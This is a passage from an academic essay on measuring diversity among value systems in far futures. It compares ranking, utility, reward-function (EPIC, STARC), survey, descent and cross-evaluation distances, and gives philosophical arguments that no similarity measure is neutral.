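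To measure diversity, we could describe a conflicted agent as a distribution over value systems, such as half A and half D. Livermore similarly treats lives as distributions over experiences. The distance between two distributions could be the weight that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. An agent that is half A and half D would then be 5 away from both A and D.

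The alternative is to list the agent's parts as separate members. If the torn civilization is the only one, it scores 10 as a single distribution and 20 as a list of parts. If pure A and pure D civilizations also exist, treating it as a distribution raises the total from 20 to 25, while listing its parts adds nothing. The distribution seems better to me in both cases. Nobody in the torn civilization is devoted to the sacred order as D's adherents are, and a life spent balancing two ideals may be unlike a life devoted to either.

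But "half A and half D" could also describe a civilization where half the people are devoted to pleasure and half to the sacred order. If we compare people, that civilization scores 20, while one where everybody is torn between the two scores 10. We therefore have to specify whose values the distribution describes.

A single ranking of outcomes can't represent some agents, because their preferences look incoherent. Suppose a civilization prefers a park to a temple, a canal to the park, and the temple to the canal. MacAskill and Ord show how a pattern like this can come from coherent parts. Applied to this civilization, their explanation would be that one third of the people rank the temple first, then the canal, then the park. Another third prefer the canal, then the park, then the temple, and the rest prefer the park, then the temple, then the canal. Each of the civilization's three preferences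 then has a two-thirds majority. Recording the three rankings and their weights preserves what these people care about, which would be lost if we recorded only the civilization's circular preferences.

Values can also conflict over time. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats a person whose values change as several selves whose values need aggregating. A civilization that spent a million years on pleasure and the next million on a sacred order would have one value system at any moment but two over its history. Someone comparing futures should say whether a diversity score describes a moment or the whole history.

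### Reporting more than one level

The choice of level can reverse a ranking in real data. In *Analysis of conservation priorities of Iberoamerican cattle based on autosomal microsatellite markers*, the Guabalá, Romosinuano and Criollo Patagonico breeds contribute the most diversity by Weitzman's method, which measures only differences between breeds. But because these breeds are inbred, they are also among those whose loss would most increase the average diversity within breeds. A small, isolated sect whose members all share the same strange beliefs would probably also add a lot to the diversity between groups while lowering the average diversity within them.

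There is no agreed way to weight the levels when combining them into a single score. *Insights into the genetic diversity of indigenous goats and their conservation priorities* uses three schemes. One weights differences between breeds by the fraction of all variation that lies between breeds, another gives them five times the weight of variation within breeds, and the third weights the two equally. For the French horses, the first scheme would give differences between breeds about a tenth of the weight and the second five sixths.

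It is better to report results at two or more levels and say which comparisons have the same result at every level. Analysts should choose the levels before calculating the scores, and each comparison should use the same level for both futures. Here are three futures built from the four-system example.

| | Diversity by person | Diversity by civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in: one civilization holds A, another holds D | 20 | 20 |
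| Competitive: three civilizations, each the same mixture of A, B and C | 18 | 10 |
| Competitive: three civilizations, each the same mixture of A, B, C and D | 28 | 10 |

The locked-in future is more diverse than the first competitive future both among people and among civilizations. Compared with the second competitive future, it is less diverse among people but more diverse among civilizations. Calling either of those two more diverse overall therefore requires an argument for which level to use.

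The same check works for the choice of content. Suppose the two civilizations in the locked-in future profess A and D, live by them and would keep them after reflection, so that this future scores 20 whether we compare professed values, conduct or values after reflection. The future with three civilizations that don't all live by their creeds scores 26 on professed values, but below 20 on conduct and on reflection.

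## Measuring the distance between two value systems

The distances in the four-system example were rough judgments. To replace them, we need a procedure that takes two value systems, described in a standard form, and returns a number. Social choice theorists have such procedures for voters' rankings, computer scientists for the goals of learning machines, and geneticists for populations and species. Another method is to measure how bad the outcome would be, by each value system's standards, if the other were followed. These methods use different information and can give different results about which pairs are far apart. Choosing among them is partly a judgment about which disagreements between value systems matter.

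### Counting disagreements between rankings

Suppose all we know about each value system is how it ranks a shared list of outcomes. The Kendall distance (or Kemeny distance) between two rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes that appear in opposite orders. The largest possible distance is m(m − 1)/2, the total number of pairs in a list of m outcomes, and it occurs only when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

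Here are four rankings of six possible futures, numbered in A's order of preference. They are contrived to give the distances in the example.

| Value system | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A (pleasure) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B (satisfied preferences) | 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 |
| C (individual rights) | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 6 |
| D (sacred order) | 4, 6, 5, 1, 2, 3 |

A and B order two pairs of futures differently (1 and 2, and 5 and 6), so their distance is 2. C reverses A's order for all six pairs among the first four futures. D differs from A on 10 of the 15 pairs.

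The distances depend heavily on which futures are on the list. If futures 5 and 6 were left out, the distance from A to C would still be 6, but the distance from A to D would fall to 3, so the sacred order would seem closer to pleasure than individual rights do.

*Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* (Hashemi and Endriss, 2014) also considers two other distances. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each outcome moves between one ranking and the other. By this measure, A is at distance 4 from B, 8 from C and 18 from D, so C is twice as far from A as B is, instead of three times as far. The discrete distance is 0 if two rankings are identical and 1 otherwise. With that distance, Weitzman's function amounts to counting value systems.

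The Kendall distance can also cover ties. If one value system prefers x to y and the other is indifferent, the pair adds half a point to the distance.

Hashemi and Endriss measure the diversity of a group of voters in several ways, including by adding up the Kendall distances between all pairs. They drew a million groups of 50 voters, each ranking five options at random, and another million from the course preferences of students in Kraków. The student groups were generally less diverse, as one would expect of people with something in common. Among the random groups, the more diverse ones more often had cyclical majority preferences, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The largest distance between any two voters was much less informative than the sum, because it took only two different values across the million random groups.

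There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two value systems. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (2025) calls the literature on the polarization and diversity of rankings "still not at all conclusive".

One weakness of the Kendall distance is that it counts a disagreement about the two best futures the same as one about the two worst. If civilizations build the best future they can, the order at the bottom may never matter. *Preference diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2025) compares eight ways of deciding what a new ranking contributes to a set. In the simplest, a ranking contributes only if its top choice is new. In another, which the paper calls the Condorcet model, a ranking contributes if it places some x above some y and no ranking already in the set does.

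In the Condorcet model, if every pairwise comparison has a weight of one, adding a second ranking to a first raises diversity by exactly the Kendall distance between them. But Ammann and Puppe point out that two opposite rankings are then already as diverse as a set can be, however many items they rank, because every possible comparison occurs in one or the other. They consider this too coarse. Weitzman's function doesn't have this problem, even with Kendall distances, because a third ranking always adds at least its distance to the nearer of the two.

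Nobody could rank every possible future, but one can estimate the Kendall distance from a sample of pairs. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2025) does something similar with choices between train journeys. Its method sorts travelers into groups and infers a value system for each. The "discordance" between two value systems is the fraction of compared pairs on which they disagree, averaged over the travelers. On the full list of six futures, the discordance would be 2/15 between A and B and 10/15 between A and D.

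This method assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way and differs only in how much weight they give it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption, partly because shared meanings make value systems easier to compare. The assumption is plausible for travelers who all know what a cheap or comfortable train is, but it seems much less plausible for civilizations that separated a million years ago and may no longer agree on what counts as a person, let alone as a violation of a person's rights.

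### Utilities and the strength of preferences

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one value system gives four outcomes the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 10, and another gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rankings are identical, so the Kendall distance is 0, but the two value systems imply different choices under risk. Under the first, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than getting the third outcome for certain if the chance of the best is more than 20 percent. Under the second, that chance has to be more than two-thirds.

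We can't measure the distance by subtracting one list of utilities from the other, because the scale and the zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. Doubling every number in the first list and adding 5 gives 5, 7, 9 and 25, which represents exactly the same preferences, including preferences between gambles. Yet the straight-line distance between the old list and the new one is about 18. Opposite preferences can also have nearly equal utilities. A value system that gives two outcomes the utilities 0 and 0.01 is the reverse of one that gives them 0.01 and 0, but the numbers are almost the same.

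The Pearson distance avoids both errors. It is

d = √((1 − r)/2),

where r is the correlation between the two lists. To calculate it, one can subtract each list's average from its entries, rescale each list to have length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the lists differ only in scale and zero point, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For the two lists above, r is about 0.875 and the distance is about 0.25.

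All of that distance comes from the fourth outcome, because without it the two lists would be identical. Like the Kendall distance, the Pearson distance therefore depends on which outcomes are included, and it also depends on how much weight each outcome gets.

Another difficulty is that distances between unrelated value systems bunch together. If most value systems in the far future were unrelated, nearly all the Pearson distances would be about 0.7, and Weitzman's function would do little more than count the value systems.

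Some value systems have no utility function. C might hold that no benefit, however large, could justify punishing an innocent person, and no finite utility for the punishment can express that. Others only rank outcomes. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a value system as an ordering, so under its definition the utilities 0, 1, 2, 10 and 0, 1, 2, 3 represent the same value system.

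### Reward functions

A version of this problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize its total reward over time. A reward function gives a number to each transition, which is a move from one state to another by some action. Later rewards usually count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Researchers often have to learn the reward function from human choices or demonstrations, and they want to know how close the learned function is to the true one.

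Two reward functions can differ in more than scale and zero point and still favor the same behavior. Imagine that pilgrims gain a point for every mile they travel toward a temple and lose one for every mile they travel away. Ignoring discounting, the total for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends, so detours gain nothing. Adding these points to what the pilgrims already care about wouldn't change which route is best between two given places. This is called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number.

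Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It replaces each reward function R with a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action, E stands for an average, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping cancels out. For example, a bonus for being in s′ raises the reward for entering it and lowers the average reward for leaving it by the same discounted amount. EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the two standard forms, calculated over some chosen distribution of transitions.

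Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits regret, which is the reward lost, as measured by one function, by following the best policy for the other instead of its own. The limit holds whichever function measures the loss, even in untested environments. It is loose, though, because it multiplies the distance by the size of the rewards and by 16/(1 − γ), among other things. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that fraction alone is 1,600.

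They also tested EPIC on a simulated maze, with four reward functions learned by different methods. Two were within 0.07 of the true reward, and policies trained on them earned about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and policies trained on them earned −27 and −31. The two closer reward functions still led to good results after the researchers moved the maze's wall.

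However, Gleave and colleagues showed that EPIC can miss an important difference. They built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. Random exploration rarely reached that spot, so the distance measured on its transitions was only 0.017. A mixture of random and expert behavior reached it more often, and the distance rose to about 0.40. The policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the other policies. Two civilizations might likewise agree about every case anyone has examined and be bitterly opposed on one that nobody has.

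EPIC gives no lower limit on regret, so a large distance between two reward functions doesn't guarantee that a policy optimized for one would do badly by the other. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could guarantee this in every environment. For example, if the next state were random regardless of the action taken, all policies would do equally well by any reward function.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by holding the environment fixed. It also puts each reward function in a standard form, removes the scale, and measures the distance between the results. But its standard form removes one more irrelevant difference, which is how an action's reward is divided among the states it could lead to by chance. This division doesn't affect the choice of policy as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

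A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that it also sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. They show that EPIC sets neither limit on this measure of regret, and that it can give a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies identically. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, and 0.873 for a variant of that STARC distance.

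Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure distance between reward functions. They prove that any two distances with the same guarantees are equivalent, which means only that the ratio between them stays within fixed limits. That may be enough to tell whether a learned reward is close to the true one, but Weitzman's function adds distances, so their exact sizes matter. For example, one distance could place C at 6 from both A and B while an equivalent one places it at 9, and that difference would be enough to make A, B and C together more diverse than A and D.

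Estimation errors could cause a similar problem. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The test only required the four comparison rewards to come out in the expected order, and they did. But a diversity score would count the copy as a substantially different value system.

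*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. It introduces DARD, which relies on transitions closer to what is physically possible. Skalse and colleagues reply that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and that it has no proven limit on regret.

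Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that both EPIC and DARD need data on too many of the possible transitions. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighboring square will make fewer than 400 of them. STARC has a different drawback, because it requires estimates of long-run reward that can take a lot of computation. The distance they propose, SRRD, adds terms that make the standard form less sensitive to missing transitions. They used SRRD to classify agents by reward functions inferred from their behavior, and found that it gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent than between rewards from different agents. This is close to what a comparison of value systems requires, although the agents were things like video game characters.

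*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which examines methods that improve a reward function over repeated rounds, provides less encouraging evidence. On one set of tasks, the resulting rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from a reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random ones. But among these rewards, the distance hardly predicted how well the trained policies performed, with a correlation of −0.08 on that set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

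The distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 in the maze test but covered a much narrower range here. It seems that EPIC can distinguish a related goal from an unrelated one, but that small differences in distance mean little. I expect the same of any distance between value systems. If D were 0.7 from A and B were 0.2, that would probably reflect a real difference, but I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the difference between 0.2 and 0.25.

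### Surveys

When the value systems belong to whole populations, one can ask their members questions. Geneticists compare populations with a fixation index, the fraction of all variation that lies between them:

F = (H_T − H_S)/H_T.

For a survey question, H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and H_S is the same chance calculated within each population and then averaged across populations.

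If 10 percent of one country and 90 percent of an equally large one say yes to a question, the numbers are the same as for the gene variant on the first of Abhari and colleagues' two islands, so F is 0.32/0.5, or 0.64. With 40 and 60 percent, F is only 0.04. Averaging over many questions gives a cultural distance between the two countries. In 2020, Muthukrishna and colleagues used a cultural fixation index of this kind to measure distances between populations from their answers to the World Values Survey.

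The fixation index (F) uses everyone's answers. Comparing only the majority answers can badly misstate the distance between two countries. If 51 percent of one country and 49 percent of another say yes, the majority answers are opposite, even though F is about 0.0004. If the figures are 51 and 99 percent, the majority answers are the same, but F is about 0.31. The human baseline in the study by Xu and colleagues used majority answers, so both errors could affect it. The study's distances between AI agents don't have this problem, because each agent gave only one set of answers.

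The fixation index also has a serious flaw, which is that it understates the distance between populations that are diverse internally. For example, two civilizations might be asked to name the most important thing in life, with people in each spread evenly over ten answers and no answer occurring in both. Nobody in either civilization agrees with anybody in the other, yet F is only about 0.05. This is because two people chosen at random already have a 0.9 chance of giving different answers within each civilization, and combining the civilizations raises that chance only to 0.95. If each civilization were unanimous, with a different answer, F would be 1. Taking the chance that two people from different civilizations disagree, and subtracting the average chance within each, has much the same problem, since it gives 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. A measure that treats the two cases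 alike would have to use the overlap between the two sets of answers, which is zero in both.

Survey questions also have to be about something specific. Answers to a question about divorce may reveal more about a country's laws and housing costs than about what its people ultimately care about. The same question would mean nothing to a civilization without marriage.

### Time since a common ancestor

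For species, Livermore suggests using the time since two of them last shared an ancestor. The equivalent for value systems is the time since two traditions split. If A and B separated 200 years ago, C separated from their common ancestor 600 years ago, and D separated from all of them 1,000 years ago, measuring in centuries gives the distances in the example. Separation times fit a tree as long as traditions never merge, so the distances are ultrametric and Weitzman's function is easy to calculate.

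Weitzman used genetic distances between cranes in roughly this way. These distances are approximately proportional to the time since two species diverged, provided that DNA changes at a roughly constant rate in all species. Since the two crowned cranes split off first, the black crowned crane should then be equally far from the thirteen non-crowned species. In Weitzman's data, its distances from them range from 336 for the Eurasian crane to 417 for the demoiselle, a difference of almost a quarter. Some of this variation is presumably measurement error. Weitzman also calls it "much more controversial" that genetic distances reflect physical and behavioral differences, even crudely.

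Values are unlikely to change at a constant rate. A civilization might keep the same values for 10,000 years and then abandon them in a generation, and one able to redesign its own motives could abandon them within hours. Its measured distance from a sister civilization would barely change, however different their values had become. Conversely, two traditions that separated long ago could independently come to care only about pleasure, and the measure would still place them far apart.

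Livermore's example of space colonies with identical founding populations shows how large this error could become. He assumes that the colonies remain extremely similar, but a measure based on descent would place them further apart every year. The same would happen in a locked-in future. If an authority protected two nearly identical value systems for a billion years, the measure would assign them an enormous distance.

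One could correct for this by measuring how much each tradition has changed since the split, rather than how long ago the split was. But measuring that change requires a way to measure the distance between a tradition's earlier and later values, which is the problem we started with.

### How much each would lose if the other won

People often care about the distance between value systems because they want to know how bad it would be if someone else's values shaped the future. We can try to measure this directly. Let a* be A's ideal future and d* be D's. A's loss from D's victory, as a fraction of what is at stake, is

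L(A, D) = [u(a*) − u(d*)] / [u(a*) − u(w)],

where u is A's utility function and w is the worst feasible future by A's standards. This is similar to the regret that STARC limits, but only for the two ideal futures.

This table gives stipulated losses for the four-system example, multiplied by 10 so that a loss of 10 would be as bad as the worst feasible future.

| Loss according to | A's ideal | B's ideal | C's ideal | D's ideal |
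|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (pleasure) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** (satisfied preferences) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **C** (individual rights) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| **D** (sacred order) | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A loses only 2 if D's ideal future comes about, perhaps because devout people are usually happy. D loses 8 if A's ideal future comes about, because a world of pleasure without worship is nearly worthless by D's standards. Similarly, C loses more from compulsory worship than D loses from a free society in which some people still choose to worship.

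A distance has to be the same in both directions, so we have to combine the two losses into one number. Adding them gives the distances in the example. A and B lose 1 each, so the distance between them is 2. A and D lose 2 and 8, and C and D lose 7 and 3, so both pairs are 10 apart.

The sum doesn't show who would lose. A supporter of A would lose little under D's ideal future, but a supporter of D would lose a great deal under A's. The distance between A and D is 10, and it would also be 10 if each lost 5. The sum also doesn't show which future would make the best compromise. Under C's ideal future, supporters of the other three lose a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, much less than the totals for B's (11), D's (13) and A's (14). Yet by total distance from the other three, C seems less central (22) than A or B (18 each).

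Other ways of combining the losses give different results. If the distance is the smaller of the two losses, A and D are 2 apart, and so are B and C. If it is the larger loss, A and D are 8 apart, while B and C are 4 apart. The larger loss seems more appropriate for someone worried about conflict, since one side with a lot to lose may be enough to start a war. The smaller loss might suit someone looking for values that at least one party could tolerate. Neither is obviously what we want from a measure of diversity.

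Livermore deals with a similar asymmetry when he suggests the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence as a distance between experiences or lives. He represents an experience as a probability distribution over possible features. The divergence from P to Q is

KL(P, Q) = the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all features x.

With logarithms to base 2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record features drawn from P using a code designed for Q. If P gives two features probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits from P to Q and 0.53 bits from Q to P. The symmetrized version combines the two, for example by adding them to get 1.27 bits.

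Livermore mistakenly calls the divergence the "mutual information" between the distributions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so it is high when the variables are closely related, whereas the divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The mistake doesn't undermine the proposal, but applying the divergence to value systems would raise another problem, because it is infinite if P gives some weight to a feature and Q gives it none. If we described each value system by the weights it gives to different things, and D gave worship a small weight while A gave it none, D would be infinitely far from A.

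Another difficulty with cross-evaluation, the comparison of ideal futures, is that the size of a loss depends on the worst feasible future. If someone discovered a way to create suffering on a vast scale, A's worst future might be ten times as far below A's ideal as before. A's losses would then all shrink to a tenth, even though A's opinion of D's ideal hadn't changed.

A may also have more than one ideal future. A might be indifferent between a blissful world with temples and an equally blissful one without them, but D's loss would depend heavily on which of the two A chose. One could use D's average loss over all the futures that A ranks equal first, or the smallest loss, assuming A would break ties in D's favor.

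The last problem is that two value systems with the same ideal can disagree about everything else. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The difference doesn't show while A is available, because both choose it. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the state the user likes least. Similarly, two civilizations that agree about how to use a galaxy could disagree about what to do with only one planet. It would help to repeat the calculation for several levels of resources and average the losses.

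### What each distance requires us to know

All five approaches are easier to apply to present-day people than to agents who don't exist yet. They also require different things.

| Approach | What one must know about each future value system |
|---|---|
| Rankings | How it orders a shared list of outcomes |
| Utilities and rewards | Which gambles it would accept, and for reward functions, which situations could arise |
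| Surveys | How many of its adherents would answer the same questions |
| Descent | When it separated from the others |
| Cross-evaluation | Its ideal future, its worst feasible future, and how good the others' ideals are by its standards |

Descent is the only one of these measures that we could use without knowing what future agents will value. If a civilization sends out colonies, we could use the launch dates to calculate the distances between their value systems. But this works only if values drift apart at a steady rate. That assumption is least credible in a locked-in future, so descent would be a poor basis for comparing a locked-in future with a competitive one.

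Surveys are least useful for distant futures, since their main advantage is recording how real people's answers vary. A researcher could ask language models to answer on behalf of imagined civilizations, but the results would mostly reflect how the models portray those civilizations.

The remaining approaches require someone to write the value systems down. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distance metrics as particularly suitable when data with the true rewards are available. Invented value systems would meet this condition, since whoever invents them decides what they value. One practical approach is to describe perhaps two dozen futures, including each value system's ideal and some mediocre and terrible ones, and ask several people to rate every future from 0 to 100 by the standards of each value system. With a dozen value systems, each person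 would give 288 ratings. The same ratings could be used to calculate Kendall distances, Pearson distances and cross-evaluation losses, and differences between the raters would give some idea of the error in each.

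## Why no distance between value systems is neutral

To use any of the distances in the last section, someone has to choose which outcomes, questions or features to compare two value systems on, and how much each counts. The formulas don't determine these choices, which can reverse a comparison between two futures. Some philosophers doubt that there is any neutral way to make them.

### Which outcomes to compare

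How far apart two value systems look depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose two value systems rank four ordinary outcomes in the same order. They agree on all six pairs, so the Kendall distance between them is 0. Then two extreme outcomes are added, a galaxy full of monasteries and a galaxy full of pleasure gardens. One value system ranks the monasteries first and the pleasure gardens last, and the other does the opposite. They now disagree on 9 of the 15 pairs, because they order the two extremes differently and also disagree on how each extreme compares with each of the four ordinary outcomes. If the list had 100 ordinary outcomes instead of four, and they still ranked those in the same order, they would disagree on 201 of 5,151 pairs, or about 4 percent.

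Changing the list can also change which of two futures scores as more diverse. With the six futures in the last section, A and D together score 20, while A, B and C score 18. Without futures 5 and 6, A and D score 13, while A, B and C score 17.

One could argue that the distance of 0 was a mistake, because the two value systems disagreed about monasteries all along and four ordinary outcomes were too few to reveal it. This is a good reason to include extreme outcomes, especially since a civilization with a galaxy's resources might bring them about. But we would still have to decide how much the extremes should count. Listing every possible outcome wouldn't settle this, because the number of ordinary outcomes depends on how finely we describe them: a farming village could be one outcome, or a thousand that differ in the color of the doors.

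Weighting outcomes by their probability doesn't make the distance neutral, because the probabilities depend on who is in power. Pleasure gardens are likely if A's supporters control the future, and monasteries are likely if D's do. An analyst who used each future's own probabilities would be applying different weights to the two futures. Averaging the probabilities would give both futures the same weights, but the distance between A and D would then depend on which futures the analyst was comparing.

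The value systems under comparison also affect which outcomes seem worth listing. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* quotes an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which being real doesn't help to classify a set of actual animals but does once the set includes a centaur, a mermaid or a phoenix. Similarly, A, B, C and D all care about beings with minds, so nobody comparing them would think to include worlds without any. If a fifth value system wanted to fill space with perfect crystals, an analyst would add several lifeless worlds to the list. A and D would probably both rank those worlds near the bottom, so they would agree on a larger fraction of pairs than before.

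### Which questions to ask

A more basic problem arises even if everyone agrees on all the facts about each value system. It comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller objected to the natural answer, counting errors, on the grounds that the number of errors depends on the language used to state the theories.

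The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather makes three. Now call the weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast makes three errors, because the weather it describes is cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan. The second forecast is wrong only about the temperature.

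With value systems, the new questions can be as sensible as the old ones, so this isn't just a trick with silly words. Suppose we ask three value systems whether it is always wrong to kill an animal, a human, or an intelligent alien. System T says yes to all three. System U says yes for humans and aliens but no for animals. System V says no to all three because it permits any killing that does enough good.

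Another analyst keeps the question about animals but replaces the others with the questions of whether animals get the same protection as humans and whether they get the same protection as aliens.

| | Wrong to kill an animal, a human, an alien? | Wrong to kill an animal? Same protection as humans? As aliens? |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| **U** | no, yes, yes | no, no, no |
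| **V** | no, no, no | no, yes, yes |

T is at distance 1 from U and 3 from V under the original questions, but at distance 3 from U and 1 from V under the new ones. Each set of answers can be worked out from the other, so both analysts have the same information. They disagree about whether the most important question is which beings one may kill or whether all beings have equal standing.

The distance between U and V is 2 under both sets of questions, so the Weitzman diversity of all three systems is also the same. But an authority that can keep only T and one other system should choose V if it uses the original questions and U if it uses the new ones.

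We can't dismiss the new questions for being compounds of the old ones, because the old ones are also compounds of the new. If we start with the new questions, it is wrong to kill a human if it is wrong to kill an animal and humans and animals have the same protection, or if neither is true. Nehring and Puppe try to exclude artificial attributes by allowing "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" but not "is a mammal or lives in the ocean". This seems sensible for classifying animals, but it assumes we already have suitable basic attributes. The rule excludes "same protection" if we start with the original questions and "wrong to kill a human" if we start with the new ones.

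### Are some features natural?

One reply to Miller is that some features mark real divisions in nature, while others are artificial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to find the real ones, and our best current guess would come from our best physical theory. "Hot" or something more fundamental would presumably count as real, but "minnesotan" would not.

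We have no comparable science for deciding whether equal standing is a more natural feature of a value system than a ban on killing humans. The nearest equivalent might be the reasons adherents would give. If T's adherents forbid killing because they consider all beings equal, while V's adherents never think about equality and care only about the total good, the resemblance between T and V is a coincidence. This test helps, but it doesn't always produce a common list of features, because T's adherents might reason from equality and U's from the special dignity of intelligent beings, and each group could regard the other's central concept as a confusion.

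In *What are natural concepts?* (2018), Douven and Gärdenfors instead identify natural concepts with the cells of an optimally designed similarity space, a map on which similar things lie close together. *Conceptual Spaces* (2024) objects that accounts of this kind currently justify reasoning with such concepts only by its practical success, and argues that a more robust notion of naturalness would help. For value systems, the kind of success matters, because the concepts that best predict which civilizations will go to war might not be the ones that best describe what would be lost if a civilization disappeared.

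If we are unsure which features are natural, we could assign a probability to each set of features and average the distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this for scientific theories. With 60 percent confidence in the original questions about killing and 40 percent in the new ones, T would be 1.8 from U and 2.2 from V. At 50 percent each, both distances would be 2. For physical features, learning which ones enter into causal relations might give us evidence for these probabilities. For value systems, the probabilities would mostly express a judgment about what matters.

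The philosopher Pavel Tichý gave a more radical reply in 1978, denying that the two descriptions of the weather mean the same thing. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by its neighbors. Hot, rainy and windy weather is one step away from cold, rainy and windy weather, but the supposed translations of these descriptions are three steps apart, so they can't both be accurate. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that people who use different basic concepts aren't describing the same possibilities, and a planner would still have to decide whose diversity score to use.

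### Counting every feature

We can't avoid choosing by counting every feature equally, according to an argument in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a 2020 French translation of Nelson Goodman's essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". If sharing one property is enough to make things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. Goodman then shows that every pair of things shares the same number of properties.

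The argument treats a property as the class of things that have it, so any class counts as a property. Four value systems, A, B, C and D, form 15 non-empty classes. A and B both belong to exactly four of them: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and D also share exactly four. In general, any two of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem leads to the same conclusion. It implies that the ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if we count every property that "and", "or" and "not" can build from a basic list. If the basic list is three yes-or-no commitments, there are eight possible value systems, including T, U and V. There are 256 properties, one for each way to answer yes or no for all eight systems. We can sort these properties into 128 pairs that differ only in whether T has them. In each pair, T has exactly one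 property and U has both or neither, so T and U agree on exactly one. They therefore agree on exactly 128 properties, and so do T and V.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the theorem as one case of a general dependence on language. Another is Goodman's "grue", an invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Miller swapped one set of three questions for another, whereas Watanabe's theorem uses all possible questions at once, which makes all pairs equally similar.

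If every feature has equal weight, all value systems are equally far apart, and Weitzman diversity just counts them. A useful distance therefore has to give some features more weight than others. The tree for A, B, C and D gives positive weight to only six of the 15 classes, one for each branch. The weight of a class is the length of the branch that only its members share, such as 4 for the class of A and B. The distance between two value systems is the total weight of the classes that contain the first but not the second, and it is the same whichever comes first. The class of C and D has no weight, but someone who thinks it important that both forbid certain acts whatever the consequences could give it a weight of 4 and subtract 4 from the weight of each of the classes C alone and D alone. C and D would then be 6 apart instead of 10, and every other distance would stay the same.

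### Importance depends on the purpose

Goodman considers counting only important properties, but replies that importance varies with context and interests. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, while the bags' owners compare them by destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two holding colorless liquids and one holding a bright red liquid. The colorless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

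Even features that seem to lie on a single scale have this problem. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D just above it than to the C an octave higher, but a musician might say that the two Cs are more alike.

Similarity is still meaningful. Goodman compares it to motion, which is also definite only relative to a frame of reference. But in Goodman's view, specifying the frame completes a claim about motion, while specifying the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because one could just say that they share that property.

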